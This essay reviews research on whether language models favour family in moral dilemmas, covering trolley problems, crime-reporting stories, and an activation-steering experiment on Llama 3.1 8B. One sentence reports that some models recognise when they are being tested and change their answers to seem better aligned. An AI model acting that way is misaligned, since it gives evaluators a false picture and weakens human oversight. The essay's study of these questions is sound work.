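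In these stories, helping a relative always means breaking a rule, and models may respond differently when a relative's life is weighed against strangers' lives. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) put 27 trolley problems to leading models of mid-2025, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In all 15 sets of answers, the model diverted a trolley from five people onto one, but in only six did it do so when the one was "your mother". In 13 of the 15, the model refused to divert a trolley from its best friend onto a stranger. These answers resemble a partial norm with limits, because most of the models would let five strangers die to spare a mother but would not kill a stranger to save a friend. The evidence is weak because each result rests on a single story and some of the scenario texts do not match their titles.

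### Reporting a brother

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests whether models protect people who have done wrong. In its stories, someone witnesses a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member commit assault, fraud or burglary. The crimes have four levels of severity, from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating someone so badly that they need hospital care. The model then answers one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it". There are 27 variations of each combination of question, severity and relationship, making 1,296 prompts. The researchers gave them to six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

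On average, the models called reporting right more than 90% of the time and said they would report about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. Closer relationships lowered these predictions far more than they lowered the other two answers. For example, when a best friend had burgled a house, o3-mini said that reporting him was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

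The models therefore represent the pull of loyalty but do not follow it in their own decisions. People seem to do the reverse. In Lee and Holyoak's experiments, participants thought a brother's crime just as unethical as a stranger's but were less willing to report him. People therefore show more kin bias when asked about their own conduct, whereas these models apply the impartial rule.

However, the wording may account for part of this. In the story, *someone* witnesses a crime by *their* sibling, but the question is whether *you* report it. Taken literally, the culprit is not the model's sibling, and many people who would protect their own brother would report somebody else's. The study also lacks a good human comparison. Four annotators judged 80 of the stories, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions. But the researchers had asked them whether each crime *should*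 be reported, so the correlation can't show whether the models predict behaviour accurately.

### Turning the response to family up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also changed how strongly a model responds to family, without retraining it. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running. The researchers did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, in three steps:

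1. They gave the model the original and family versions of a story and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, in one middle layer. Subtracting the first list from the second gives a difference dᵢ for story i.
2. They averaged these differences over 106 stories to get a single direction, s = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The weight wᵢ is how much the family version raised the model's probability of breaking the rule, or zero if it did not raise it.
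3. When the model read a new story, they added α × s to its activations, then rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α should make the model respond more strongly to family, and a negative α less strongly.

On 32 new stories, the family shift was about 0.058 without steering, and each unit increase in α raised it by about 0.017. By this linear estimate, an α of about −3.4 would remove the shift, and an α of about 3.8 would raise it to the 0.122 found in people. Stronger steering lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by one to three percentage points. The strongest steering in either direction also changed the model's response to family more than written instructions did, such as one to treat everyone as having equal standing.

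The direction may not represent kinship. Adding it to the original stories, which contain no relatives, also made the model more willing to break rules, by about 0.020 per unit of α. The model may have begun to treat strangers like family, or the direction may partly represent willingness to break rules, which the weights in step 2 select for. A better test would use stories in which favouring a relative means *keeping* a rule, such as one where a man could break a promise to his sister to help strangers. If steering toward family made the model break the promise, the direction would be promoting rule-breaking rather than partiality.

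Sauter and Schirmer suggest making an AI system for legal work less sensitive to context, and adjusting a personal assistant's sensitivity to suit particular values. This resembles the division between impartial institutions and partial persons. But one setting per product would be too crude for an assistant like Ruth's, which may also have access to her clinic's booking system.

### What could explain the gap

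The wording of the question could explain much of the gap between models and people. Sauter and Schirmer told people to go with their gut feeling and choose an action, which may produce more kin-biased answers than asking what is acceptable. In the experiment by Tassy and colleagues, closeness to the victim changed answers about what is acceptable by 12 points and answers about what people would do by 28, so the first change was 43% of the second. The average model's family shift is also about 43% of people's. The match is presumably a coincidence, but it shows that a gap this large could arise if models answered as if asked what is acceptable.

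Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three wordings and both orders of the options, so neither a particular wording nor a preference for the first option explains their results. When they turned on step-by-step reasoning in two models, the family shift fell slightly, from 0.047 to 0.033 in GPT-5.1 and from 0.061 to 0.051 in Qwen3 8B. The absence of reasoning therefore doesn't explain why these models respond less to family than people do.

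Models may also show smaller shifts because their initial answers are more decisive. In the human survey, a family tie raised the share who would break the rule from 57% to 69%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If a model starts at 5%, the same multiplication raises it only to about 8%. The same change in odds can therefore produce a percentage-point shift about a quarter as large. But decisiveness should reduce all three kinds of shift, so it doesn't explain why family has the smallest effect on models.

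Training data could affect how partial models are if they learn more from text that states moral principles than from text that shows how families behave. No study here tests this. Models trained on the least text had almost no family shift (0.008), but they were also old and small, so the amount of text may not be the cause.

The evidence that later training matters is somewhat better. Sauter and Schirmer compared three models that different developers had built from the same version of Mistral 7B. The correlations between the models' family shifts and people's were −0.24, −0.05 and 0.18. The models began with the same training data, so later training must explain any real difference, but with only 20 stories these differences could be due to chance. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares four versions of the open model OLMo, and the gaps between their three kinds of answer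 vary widely. One version predicted that people would report crimes 75% of the time but called reporting right only 58% of the time. All four had already gone through some later training, so the comparison can't show whether that training created the gaps.

The effect of raters on a model's partiality remains untested. Raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they may apply norms that they would not follow with their own families. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with ratings of what is right and the other with ratings of what people would do for their own relatives, and compare how much each copy's judgements shift when family is involved.

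Nobody has isolated the effect of written principles either. Anthropic trains its models partly on such principles, yet their average family shift was 0.058, slightly above Meta's 0.049 and Mistral's 0.045. Because these companies' models differ in many other ways, this counts only against the simplest explanation, that written principles remove partiality. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers directly train for. This might explain why models are lenient about disloyalty, but he hasn't tested it.

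### From a story to a user's request

Ruth is far more likely to ask an assistant to improve her daughter's school application than to decide whether to kill a gang leader. The assistant can help without comparing the girl with other applicants. A model might answer that everyone's children matter equally and still write her an excellent letter, because it treats the request as a writing task. Another might answer that parents may put their own children first, but include a warning about unfairness in its reply when Ruth asks for help.

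In the stories, the model also has to imagine that it has a family, whereas an assistant acts for someone who really has one. Developers ask their models to serve the user's aims within limits, so an assistant's partiality in practice may depend more on whose instructions it follows than on what it says about an imaginary mother. An assistant can also ask Ruth what she wants or suggest a compromise, which the model cannot do in these tests.

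Kirgis cites work by Nunes and colleagues, who found significant inconsistencies between models' answers to two surveys of moral values, one about abstract considerations and the other about particular acts. Sauter and Schirmer write that some models can recognise when they are being tested and change their answers to seem better aligned.

A more useful test would give an assistant tools and real tasks. Researchers could ask it to find Ruth's daughter an earlier appointment, first as a parent's assistant and then as the manager of the clinic's queue, and record every action it takes. They could then repeat both tasks with a stranger's child in her place. A good assistant should search for cancellations for whichever child its user asks about, but never move either child ahead of a sicker one. None of the five studies includes such a test.

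### A correction that nobody chose?

These studies compare models with groups such as American survey participants and young Europeans, not with the people who supplied the models' ratings, so they cannot show that training made a model more impartial than the judgements it learned from. If the raters gave impartial answers, the model may have learned their judgements faithfully, and its difference from the other groups may come from the company's choice of raters or questions.

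The reporting study gives even less reason to suspect a correction. The models' actions matched their own judgements of what was right, which is what most designers would want. Without people's answers to the same question, nobody can tell whether those judgements are unusually impartial. Many partialists would also say that a man should report his brother for beating someone badly enough to put them in hospital. The models' weak response to family in the stories about breaking rules, together with their high scores on impartial beneficence, is stronger evidence of an accidental correction. No company appears to have set out to halve the influence of family, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not say in their published documents how much a relative should count.

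A follower of Singer might welcome high scores on impartial beneficence but should be cautious about the other results. A model that won't break the law to get medicine for either a mother or a stranger is impartial between them, but it helps neither. A small shift in its answers when family is involved therefore doesn't show equal concern, which requires caring about both. The trolley case with the mother on the track also suggests that many models remain quite partial when lives are at stake. If impartiality arose by accident, further training could accidentally remove it, so a supporter of correction would want developers to choose it openly and test for it.

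A supporter of preservation would find the small family shift more worrying. Suppose Ruth asks whether she may break a minor rule to help her daughter, and the assistant gives the relationship half the weight that people around her would. Millions of parents might receive the same advice without knowing that their neighbours would say something different. But restoring the human figure of 0.122 would not necessarily make the advice better. It measures people's quick choices, some of which they might not defend, and Sauter and Schirmer warn that copying people's sensitivity could also copy their biases. To decide what to restore, a supporter of preservation would need to know how often people think it is permissible for Ruth to break the rule for her daughter, and how often they think it is permissible for a stranger's sake. People in the survey chose between two actions, so the results don't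 show this.
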